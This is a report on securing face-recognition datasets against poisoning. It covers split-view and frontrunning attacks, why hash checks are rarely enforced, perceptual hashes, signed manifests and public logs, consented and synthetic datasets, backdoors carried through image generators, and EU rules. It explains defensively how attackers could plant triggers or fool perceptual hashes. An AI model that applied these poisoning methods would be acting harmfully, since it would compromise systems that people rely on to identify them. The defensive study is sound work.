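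The curators of FaceScrub and PubFig didn't provide an official download script, so users wrote their own. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset. One FaceScrub script checks the hashes by default, and one PubFig script comes with a separate checking program that the user has to run. The other ten ignore the hashes.

After the disclosure, six collections of captioned images, none of them face datasets, added SHA-256 hashes. Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The check is optional, so it protects only people who turn it on and whose list contains hashes.

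Hashes added years after a dataset's release may not match the original images. According to Carlini and colleagues, nobody saved the original files of LAION-400M, so its hashes presumably come from a later download. If an image changed before that download, a hash check will accept the changed version and reject the original.

A list can also contain hashes that don't protect the images. LAION-5B's curators had earlier published hashes of each web address and caption. Those would reveal a change to the text, but not to the image, which a new owner of the domain could replace.

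Publicity has had a limited effect, as the curators of the three collections from 2023 released them without hashes after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings. These counts come from the paper presented in 2024 and cover only three face datasets, so they don't describe what face dataset curators provide in 2026.

### What a strict check costs

A strict program also discards perfectly good photographs that a website has merely compressed again, resized, cropped or replaced with a sharper version.

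Carlini and colleagues measured how many images a strict hash check would discard from CC-3M, using original files downloaded in 2018. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would therefore keep a third of the dataset and discard 62% of the images still available.

Nearly all of those 1.8 million rejections were probably false alarms. The same team had searched CC-3M for takeovers and found no attack. They estimated that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.08% of the collection, or about 2,600 images. A strict check would discard nearly 700 changed images for every image such an attacker could have controlled. This loss of images may be one reason so few download programs check hashes, though Carlini and colleagues did not ask the programs' developers.

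No equivalent count exists for a face dataset. PubFig is about eight years older than CC-3M, so an even smaller share of its remaining pictures may match, but the two datasets take their pictures from different websites.

Instead of deleting files that fail the check, a developer could run them through an identity filter that uses an extractor trained on unrelated data. Files that pass the check would go straight into the dataset. This would recover most of the resized photographs and remove pictures of the wrong person. It would miss clean-label poisoning with a small trigger, but such attacks mostly failed in experiments. This combination is inferred from separate results and would need testing before anyone relied on it.

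### Hashes that tolerate small changes

Perceptual hashes avoid most of the false alarms because they depend on how a picture looks, not on the exact bits in its file. A typical method shrinks the picture to a small grey square, measures its broad pattern of light and dark, and records the pattern as 64 bits. Resizing or re-encoding the picture changes few of those bits, so a download program can accept any picture whose hash differs from the original's by only a few bits.

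An attacker could also exploit this tolerance by adjusting a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash came close enough to the original's. Carlini and colleagues point to earlier research in which people altered images to fool perceptual hashes, and conclude that these hashes would not meaningfully prevent split-view poisoning.

In a face dataset, a picture with a small trigger may pass a perceptual hash check without any adjustment. The face may also fill only a small part of the listed photograph. Curators could reduce this second problem by computing another perceptual hash from the cropped face, whose position some lists already give.

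Perceptual hashes are still useful for maintenance. They should catch most placeholders, advertisements and unrelated portraits, which are common faults in old lists. A matching hash means that a picture has probably not changed by accident, but it does not rule out deliberate tampering.

### Hosting one copy for everyone

A curator can prevent split-view poisoning entirely by distributing the images instead of their URLs. Carlini and colleagues call this the simplest defence but consider it unrealistic for most of the URL lists they studied because of cost, privacy and copyright. They cite Yahoo's Flickr collection, the source of MegaFace, as a dataset with a central copy.

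Cost is a weaker objection for faces, and several face dataset curators have released image files.

When one server hosts a dataset's images, users depend on that server and the people who run it. Anyone who breaks into the server can alter the images for every later user. Images poisoned before collection also stay in the archive. If the host closes, users turn to mirrors, as they did after Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M.

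If a curator publishes a hash of the archive, the choice of host matters much less, because users can safely use a copy from any host if it matches the hash. The hash shouldn't be stored only on the original server, because it has to remain available after that server closes.

### Slower and less predictable snapshots

Against frontrunning poisoning, Carlini and colleagues propose copying pages in random order or delaying the release of a snapshot. They calculate the benefit of a random order for English Wikipedia. Moderators take about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the software copied articles in random order over 24 hours, it would reach a vandalised article within that period about 10% of the time:

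$$1-\frac{2.5}{24}\approx 0.90$$

Around 90% of articles would therefore escape a randomly timed edit, provided the attacker doesn't keep restoring it from other accounts. The calculation uses an average, so a neglected article or a language edition with few moderators would have less protection. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper's release.

A delay would help face datasets less, because nobody regularly checks celebrity photographs for wrong names. A curator could adapt the idea by downloading each picture twice, several months apart, and keeping only those that were still online and unchanged. This would exclude photographs that people had since deleted from their own pages and pictures that an attacker posted briefly, but not pictures that an attacker left up.

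For collections that nobody moderates, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. This could work for a film star whose portraits appear in dozens of newspapers, but it would exclude most pictures of less famous people, whom face datasets need for variety.

### Signatures and public logs

Digital signatures let users check whether a hash came from the curator, which they couldn't do for the reposted DeepGlint archive. The curator's software creates two linked keys, one that the curator keeps secret and one that the curator publishes. Software uses the secret key to sign the dataset's hash, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A person without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an altered archive.

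One signature can cover millions of images and their labels. The curator puts every image's hash and identity label into a single file, called a manifest, and signs the hash of that file. Changing the label on even one photograph changes the manifest, so the signature no longer matches. This would expose an attack that only relabels photographs already containing a trigger, whereas hashes of the images alone would miss it.

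Users still need a genuine copy of the public key to check a signature, and anyone who steals the secret key can sign anything. An honest curator can also unknowingly sign data that somebody poisoned before the curator collected it.

Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs to protect against a dishonest or hacked maintainer, who could sign one version of a dataset for most people and another for a chosen victim. They model the idea on certificate transparency, which publicly logs the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

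A public log for a face dataset could record each version's number, date and manifest hash. Nobody could delete or rewrite an entry without others noticing. A user would accept a dataset only if its hash appeared in the log. A maintainer who wanted to give one company a poisoned version would have to record it publicly, where other users could ask why two versions had the same number. This works only if someone reads the log, and perhaps nobody does for a dataset with no active maintainer.

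Download programs need similar protection, because a malicious one could report that every hash matched. Carlini and colleagues recommend logs for these programs too, so that everyone can confirm they are running the same code.

### Access agreements and stewardship

Some curators require people to apply before downloading a dataset, as CASIA-WebFace's did. An application can bind users to a licence and give the curator a list of people to warn if somebody later finds poisoned images.

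But an agreement doesn't prevent copying, as the many copies of MS-Celeb-1M show. A slow or restrictive application process may make unofficial copies more attractive. People who download those copies aren't on the curator's list, so they are the least likely to receive a warning.

Peng and colleagues argue that curators can't foresee every use of a dataset when they release it. They recommend that curators keep monitoring its use and updating its licence, documentation and access rules, and that users, conference organisers and other researchers share responsibility for preventing harm. They were mainly concerned with privacy and ethics, but the same arrangements would also give security researchers someone to contact about suspicious images.

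Few researchers receive money or recognition for this work. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) discusses giving the task to an independent organisation, but warns that funding would be hard to find and that universities reward new results more than maintenance. Such an organisation could keep hashes and public keys after a curator moved to other work. It could do this without storing photographs, which should make the job cheaper and legally simpler.

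Documentation also has to change with the data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposes a standard set of questions for curators to answer about their dataset, and recommends revising the datasheet with each updated version. It acknowledges that datasheets take extra work and can't anticipate every misuse. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) says that users share the responsibility and should ask where the data came from at each stage and plan for the possibility that curators withdraw a dataset. These practices make tampering easier to trace, but they can't show that a particular copy of a dataset matches its description.

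### What governments recommend

Official advice now covers most of these technical measures. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies ask curators to attach a cryptographic hash to every listed item, download the data again periodically to look for changes, and remove altered items or flag them for review. They ask users to check the hashes and discard anything that fails.

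The agencies also recommend signing the original dataset and having each person who changes it sign the revision. Organisations should record permanent changes such as cropping and resizing as new entries, verify the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run if the check fails. If the people who turned MS-Celeb-1M into MS1MV2 had kept such records, a user with the original files could distinguish cleaning from tampering.

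The agencies' passages on web datasets closely follow Carlini and colleagues, including their prices and proposed defences, so this advice isn't independent evidence that the measures work. The agencies also write that industry analysis "demonstrated" that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, but the researchers calculated that figure without making any edits.

The agencies recommend that curators certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material at publication. Face dataset curators would find this very hard, because even cleaned datasets such as MS1MV3 contain many cartoons and other errors. A curator could more honestly certify which files were in the release and how the team checked them. The agencies accept that filtering web-scale data is a best-effort task, and ask for evidence that the chosen methods work.

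For pretrained models, they recommend asking the developer for assurances about where the training data came from, and being cautious with any model that lacks them. That is reasonable advice for a company buying face recognition from a supplier, but a programmer who downloads a free extractor from an abandoned repository may have nobody to ask.

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) addresses the guidance to defence companies, federal agencies, and operators of national security systems and critical infrastructure. It does not list university groups that publish face datasets, but some of those organisations may buy products trained on the groups' data. Large customers could therefore have more influence than the document by refusing models whose suppliers can't identify the training data.

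The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives similar but shorter advice in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). In the chapter on generative AI, NIST describes hash verification as a basic integrity check, in which the provider publishes hashes and the downloader uses them to verify the data. In the chapter that covers recognition systems, it recommends access controls and mechanisms that confirm where a dataset came from and that nobody has altered it. NIST describes the guidelines as voluntary.

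### Checksums on dataset-sharing sites

Curators can conveniently publish hashes in Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets to software. Google Research's *Croissant* announced support from Kaggle and Hugging Face, two sites where volunteers have shared versions of MS-Celeb-1M. The latest edition of the standard is MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (29 January 2026).

Every description must include the dataset's licence, creator and publication date. A SHA-256 hash for each file is optional, though MLCommons strongly recommends one for datasets with version numbers. It advises waiting until a file's contents are final before publishing its hash.

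Like the hashes supplied with a torrent, a hash in this format confirms only that a download matches what a volunteer uploaded, not that it matches what InsightFace or Microsoft released. The format has a field for hashes, but that doesn't show how many face datasets on these sites use it.

When a dataset is published as a table of image URLs, the file's hash covers the table but not the photographs. To protect the images, a curator would also have to include a column with the hash of each one, and the download program would have to check it. Croissant can describe such a column, but a user who sees only the table's hash could easily think the images are protected too.

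Several example hashes in MLCommons' *Croissant* specification have 32 characters, although SHA-256 produces 64. They probably come from MD5, an older hash function that has a separate field in the specification. A program that compared a file's SHA-256 hash with one of these values would reject the file even if it were genuine.

The choice of hash function also matters for security, because researchers can create two different files with the same MD5 hash. Someone who supplied the original picture could prepare a harmless version for annotators and a poisoned one for later users. There is no known practical way to match the MD5 hash of a photograph that somebody else took, so MD5 would still detect most replacements on lapsed domains, but curators have no good reason to choose it for a new dataset.

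### Removal requests and files that never change

Many people in face datasets never agreed to be included, and some will ask curators to remove their photographs. But security and reproducibility seem to require a file that stays exactly the same. If a curator publishes only a hash of the whole archive, removing one picture produces a completely different hash, and a user who compares the two can't tell a legitimate removal from tampering.

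Separate hashes for each image solve most of this problem. Suppose version 1.0 of a dataset contains 3,000,000 images and one woman asks the curator to remove all 120 photographs of her. The curator deletes them and publishes a signed manifest for version 1.1, which lists the other 2,999,880 images with the same hashes and labels. A laboratory that already has version 1.0 can delete the 120 files and check the rest against the new manifest, without downloading the dataset again.

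Researchers can then name the version they used. Somebody who repeats an experiment with version 1.1 will know that 120 images, or 0.004% of the dataset, are missing and that the others are identical. Removing so few images is unlikely to affect training much, since Dias and colleagues removed a far larger share of MS1MV3 with almost no change in accuracy. Test sets are more sensitive to removals. The standard verification test on Labeled Faces in the Wild has 6,000 pairs of photographs, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points between two systems is only six pairs. After a removal, researchers would need to recalculate older systems' scores on the remaining pairs before comparing them with those of new systems.

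The old manifest still contains the hashes of the woman's photographs, and perhaps her name. Anyone who has one of the photographs could use its hash to confirm that she was in the dataset, though the hash doesn't reveal her face. The curator can therefore take down the old manifest and leave only the manifest's own hash in the public log. That hash reveals nothing about her, but anyone with an old copy of the manifest can use it to check that the copy is genuine.

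Under this arrangement, a curator can keep the log of versions permanently and still delete photographs. This also resolves an apparent conflict in the NSA guidance. The agencies recommend a database in which users can add entries but never change old ones, but they note that organisations may have to delete older material.

Removing people's pictures from a dataset also creates a privacy risk. Anyone with the manifests from before and after a removal can compare them and see which pictures disappeared, which draws attention to someone who wanted less of it. Curators could batch removal requests so that each new version removes many people at once. This would make it harder to connect a removal to one request, but anyone who had kept version 1.0 could still see the names.

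The same records would help with poisoned images. If somebody found 2,900 poisoned images in version 1.0, the curator could release a clean version and publish the hashes of the bad files. Users could then search their own copies within minutes, even copies downloaded from a mirror. NIST also describes methods that trace a backdoor to particular training images after somebody discovers an attack. A company can use these methods only if it knows exactly which images it trained on, so it should record the dataset version with each model.

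Derivative datasets are harder to correct because cropping an image changes its hash. Their curators could list the original image's hash beside the hash of each cropped face. If the original curator removed a photograph, the derivative's curator could then find and delete the matching crop automatically. Anyone with the original image could also repeat the cropping and compare the results, but even different versions of the same software may round a few pixels differently, so the derivative's curator would also need to publish the cropping program and its version number.

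## Do consented or synthetic faces remove the risk?

Hashes and signatures protect a dataset after its release, but they can't improve the photographs in it. A curator who doesn't want to rely on the web can pay people for photographs or generate faces of people who don't exist. Both approaches began as responses to privacy problems, but they also change who can tamper with the data.

### Two datasets built with consent

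Meta released Casual Conversations v2 in March 2023. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants from Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam. In each video, the participant reads a set passage from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* or answers one of five questions. Participants can withdraw their data at any time.

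According to Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023), outside vendors collected the videos, and human validators checked the labels and filtered the material. Having participants read a scripted passage probably protects against fraud as much as the validators do, because it is hard to find existing footage of a stranger reading that passage. Meta intends the dataset mainly for testing finished models. The licence also allows training, but not on certain labels, such as age, gender and disability.

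Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes how contributors were recruited through three vendors. Each person could submit up to ten images, including old ones, and had to sign a consent form designed to meet European data protection law. Contributors also took a short English test to check that they could understand the terms. The vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that. Anyone can withdraw and keep the money, and Sony aims to replace the withdrawn pictures.

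FHIBE's terms are stricter than Meta's. Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* limits the dataset to evaluation, except that it may be used to train methods that detect or reduce bias.

### How many contributors were honest?

Sony's team collected 28,703 images and kept 10,318. They rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for breaking the instructions, and 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. They removed another 3,848 images of 1,718 people because they suspected the person who submitted them was not the person shown.

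An automatic web search accounted for only 321 of those 3,848 removals, and 62% of its matches were false alarms. Reviewers found most of the rest by looking for contradictions, such as a landmark that didn't fit the location the contributor had given.

After these removals, the team picked 400 of the remaining 2,017 people at random and searched for their pictures by hand. They found pictures of 14 people (3.5%) online and removed those people from the dataset. If the same rate applied to the 1,617 people outside the sample, about 57 more would have had pictures online. Some of these people may have honestly submitted their own pictures, while other stolen pictures may be behind a login, where a search can't find them.

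Xiang and colleagues suspect that fair pay attracted some of the fraud. Vendors offered more to people who were hard to recruit, which gave other contributors a reason to pose as them. Allowing old photographs also made cheating easier. These contributors presumably wanted money, and nothing suggests that anyone planted a trigger. But a contributor who can get a stranger's photograph accepted could probably also get a photograph with a small trigger accepted.

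### What consent closes off

Paid collection removes the risk from lapsed domains and manipulated search results. It also limits what one dishonest contributor can do. Wearing a trigger in ten genuine photographs is a clean-label attack, and those mostly failed when the trigger was a patch. Poison-label attacks did succeed with about 0.1% of the data, which is the share of FHIBE that ten images make up.

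FHIBE's terms matter more than this arithmetic because a picture that developers use only for testing can't plant a backdoor, although it can distort the test results. Casual Conversations v2 allows training, but its average participant supplies only about 0.018% of the videos, so an attacker would probably need accomplices or several accounts.

A compromised vendor could do much more. FHIBE's three vendors handled the images, the consent forms and the first round of quality checks, so a dishonest employee could have altered the pictures of hundreds of people. Sony's staff checked every image for offensive content and wrong annotations, but they weren't looking for the same sticker appearing repeatedly.

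Altered copies remain possible for both datasets, and the right to withdraw makes a signed record of each version especially useful.

Cost is the main reason such datasets don't replace scraped ones. The FHIBE images cost nearly $308,500, or about $30 for each one kept. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform added around $450,000. At $30 each, the 5.8 million images in MS1MV2 would cost roughly $170 million. The real price should be lower, because a training set wouldn't need FHIBE's detailed annotations and could include more pictures of each person. Xiang and colleagues still consider the cost high for the amount of data modern training needs.

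### Rendered and generated faces

Synthetic datasets avoid paying contributors. DigiFace-1M is a rendered dataset, made with computer graphics. Software places a three-dimensional head in a scene, sets the hair, pose and lighting, and calculates the image. The curator knows which person each image shows because the software created that person.

Most later datasets come from generators, networks that learn from real photographs to produce faces. DCFace uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in small steps. One input sets the identity and another sets the style.

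In *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025) start from embeddings instead. They draw random lists of 512 numbers and treat each list as a new person. Random directions in 512 dimensions are rarely close together, so the team could easily draw four million identities with pairwise cosine similarities below 0.3. This is also why a master-face backdoor fails. The team adds a little noise to each list to get variations of the same person, and the generator turns each variation into a face. They call the resulting datasets VFace.

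Wu and colleagues compared extractors trained on different datasets and tested them all on real faces. The fourth column is the average over five standard tests. The last column shows how many genuine pairs the extractor accepts on IJB-C, a harder test, at a threshold where it wrongly accepts one in 10,000 pairs of different people.

| Training set | Type | Images | Average accuracy | Genuine pairs accepted |
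|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DigiFace-1M | Rendered | 1 million | 83.45% | 6.10% |
| DCFace | Generated | 0.5 million | 89.56% | 49.90% |
| CemiFace | Generated | 0.5 million | 92.30% | 85.96% |
| VFace10K | Generated | 0.5 million | 93.89% | 85.75% |
| VFace300K | Generated | 12 million | 94.93% | 88.28% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Real | 0.49 million | 94.79% | 83.44% |
| WebFace4M | Real | 4 million | 97.23% | 96.84% |

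VFace300K beats CASIA-WebFace by 0.14 percentage points on the standard tests, using about 24 times as many images. WebFace4M still performs much better than VFace300K. On IJB-C, the extractor trained on WebFace4M rejects 3.2% of genuine pairs, compared with 11.7% for the one trained on VFace300K.

A lead of 0.14 points means little, because results depend on how each team trains its extractor. Wu and colleagues list 88.20% for IDiff-Face, another generated dataset, while *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) gives 82.87% on the same five tests. In that study, WebFace4M also scores well above CASIA-WebFace. *Beyond Real Faces* concludes that synthetic datasets already outperform CASIA-WebFace but can't match the largest real collections.

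In the two FRCSyn competitions of 2024, teams trained extractors on synthetic faces, alone or mixed with real ones. In the first, the best entries trained only on synthetic faces performed worse than the organisers' extractor trained on real faces, while the best entries trained on a mixture performed better. In the second, teams could also use their own generators.

*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest synthetic datasets perform as well as real training data, and sometimes better. In the comparisons above, they do so only against CASIA-WebFace, a relatively small real dataset.

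A more basic weakness of synthetic datasets is that extractors trained on them struggle to tell identical twins apart. On 6,000 pairs of photographs from a twins collection, extractors trained on the real-face datasets CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M scored 54.17% and 64.20%, where guessing would give 50%. Only one synthetic dataset led to a score above 50%, and its 50.15% is a margin of nine pairs, which could easily be luck. Wu and colleagues suggest this happens because the generators define different people as dissimilar faces, so the datasets lack people who look as alike as siblings.

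Borsukiewicz and colleagues also asked whether synthetic faces could replace real ones in testing. They ran 24 extractors on 12 synthetic and seven real datasets. Tests on two generated datasets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, ranked the extractors much as the real tests did, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The ordinary correlation fell from 0.98 at a balanced setting to about 0.8 at the strictest setting, which allows no false matches. A secure entrance needs a strict threshold, so developers should be cautious about testing such a system only on synthetic faces.

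### What a generator takes from real photographs

A generated dataset contains no scraped photographs, but it depends on them. DCFace trained its generator on CASIA-WebFace. For VFace, Wu and colleagues trained their generator on WebFace4M and used an extractor trained on Glint360K, another large collection of real faces, to create the embeddings and filter the output. A fault in WebFace4M or Glint360K could therefore affect VFace.

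Some of the real faces used to train a generator also reappear in its output. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, compared every image in six generated datasets with every photograph used to train the generator, or to train its first stage if it had two. They ranked the pairs by embedding similarity and inspected up to 1,500 of the closest for each dataset. All six datasets contained faces that several observers unanimously judged to match a real person in the training data. Some were near copies, while others showed the same person in a different pose or lighting.

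Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also found that nearly every pair they retrieved would count as a match at a threshold that accepts one stranger in 10,000. This is weak evidence of leakage, because at that rate a new face compared with the 494,414 photographs in CASIA-WebFace would produce around 49 matches by chance. They accept that the scores alone can't prove leakage. The visual comparisons are much stronger evidence, but they don't show what share of each dataset leaks. The researchers also discarded pictures of children and pairs that didn't convince the observers.

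Filtering by similarity may not be enough. DCFace excludes generated faces that were too close to the training data, but Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel still found matches. Wu and colleagues drop any generated face whose cosine similarity with a real person in WebFace4M exceeds 0.4. They say this ensures that no identity leaks, but one extractor and one threshold can't support so strong a claim.

Removing the closest matches at least seems not to reduce accuracy. *HyperFace* (2024), which presents another generated dataset, reports no change after removing the synthetic images in the 200 closest synthetic-real pairs for each of two real collections.

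Leakage also affects security. A curator who has no real people to protect can leave the original files and their hashes online indefinitely as a reference copy for users. If real people turn up in the dataset, the curator may have to withdraw it.

### Does poison pass through a generator?

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Data-Chain Backdoor* that synthetic pictures of objects can pass on a backdoor from the data used to train their generator. They trained diffusion models on pictures in which one category carried a trigger. The models then produced normal-looking, correctly labelled pictures that also carried the trigger, and classifiers trained on those pictures learned the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, attack success ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%, depending on the trigger.

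The attack was harder with a pretrained generator. Simply continuing to train Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on poisoned pictures gave a success rate of only 2.5% with one trigger. Such generators compress images and smooth out fine detail, which can erase a faint pattern. Lu and colleagues had to redesign the trigger and the training to raise the success rate.

*From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023) found that poisoned diffusion models can amplify a trigger in their output. It also linked poisoning to the copying of training images and suggested using diffusion models to detect poisoned data.

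No published experiment appears to have tested whether poison in a scraped face dataset passes through a generator into a feature extractor. The results for objects may not carry over to faces, because one category makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, while an average person makes up about 0.01% of CASIA-WebFace. The people in a generated face dataset are also new, so nothing would make the generator keep a trigger attached to one of them. If the generator drew the trigger on random invented people, each with the right label, the extractor would probably learn to ignore the trigger.

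Wrong labels alone should affect Vec2Face+ even less, because its generator trains without identity labels. They could still affect it indirectly, through the extractor that supplies the embeddings.

An attacker who deliberately publishes a poisoned generator has a better chance because they can choose which invented people carry the trigger. An attacker who repackages the finished images can do the same without touching the generator. The identity filter that works well on real datasets may work less well on synthetic ones. Wu and colleagues found that most synthetic datasets contain folders whose faces look like different people, so a planted stranger could be mistaken for a generator error.

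### What EU law changes

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban is most clearly aimed at companies that collect faces so that their customers can search for a person.

The ban applies less clearly to training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, it does not cover databases used only to train or test models, if the people in them are not identified, but it can cover a database even if facial recognition is not its only purpose. A dataset sorted by celebrities' names is hard to classify, because anyone who computes embeddings from it has a searchable gallery. A dataset that uses random numbers as identity labels fits the exception better. The guidelines don't bind the courts. The Act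 also exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, which may cover many university projects.

Data protection law applies to scraped faces whether or not the ban does. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel say that datasets such as VGGFace2 and MS-Celeb-1M were withdrawn because of possible legal problems, and that the future supply of large face datasets is now uncertain. This legal pressure encourages consented and synthetic datasets, but it also leaves fewer reference copies of the old ones.

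Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning attacks on training data and pretrained components, which would include a backdoored extractor downloaded from a public repository. Remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for wanted people, counts as high-risk, but a system that only confirms a person's claimed identity does not. An office door that checks a face against one employee's record may therefore fall outside the duty.

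The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for remote biometric identification and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The duty will fall on the company that supplies the finished system, not on a volunteer who hosts a copy of the dataset used to train it.
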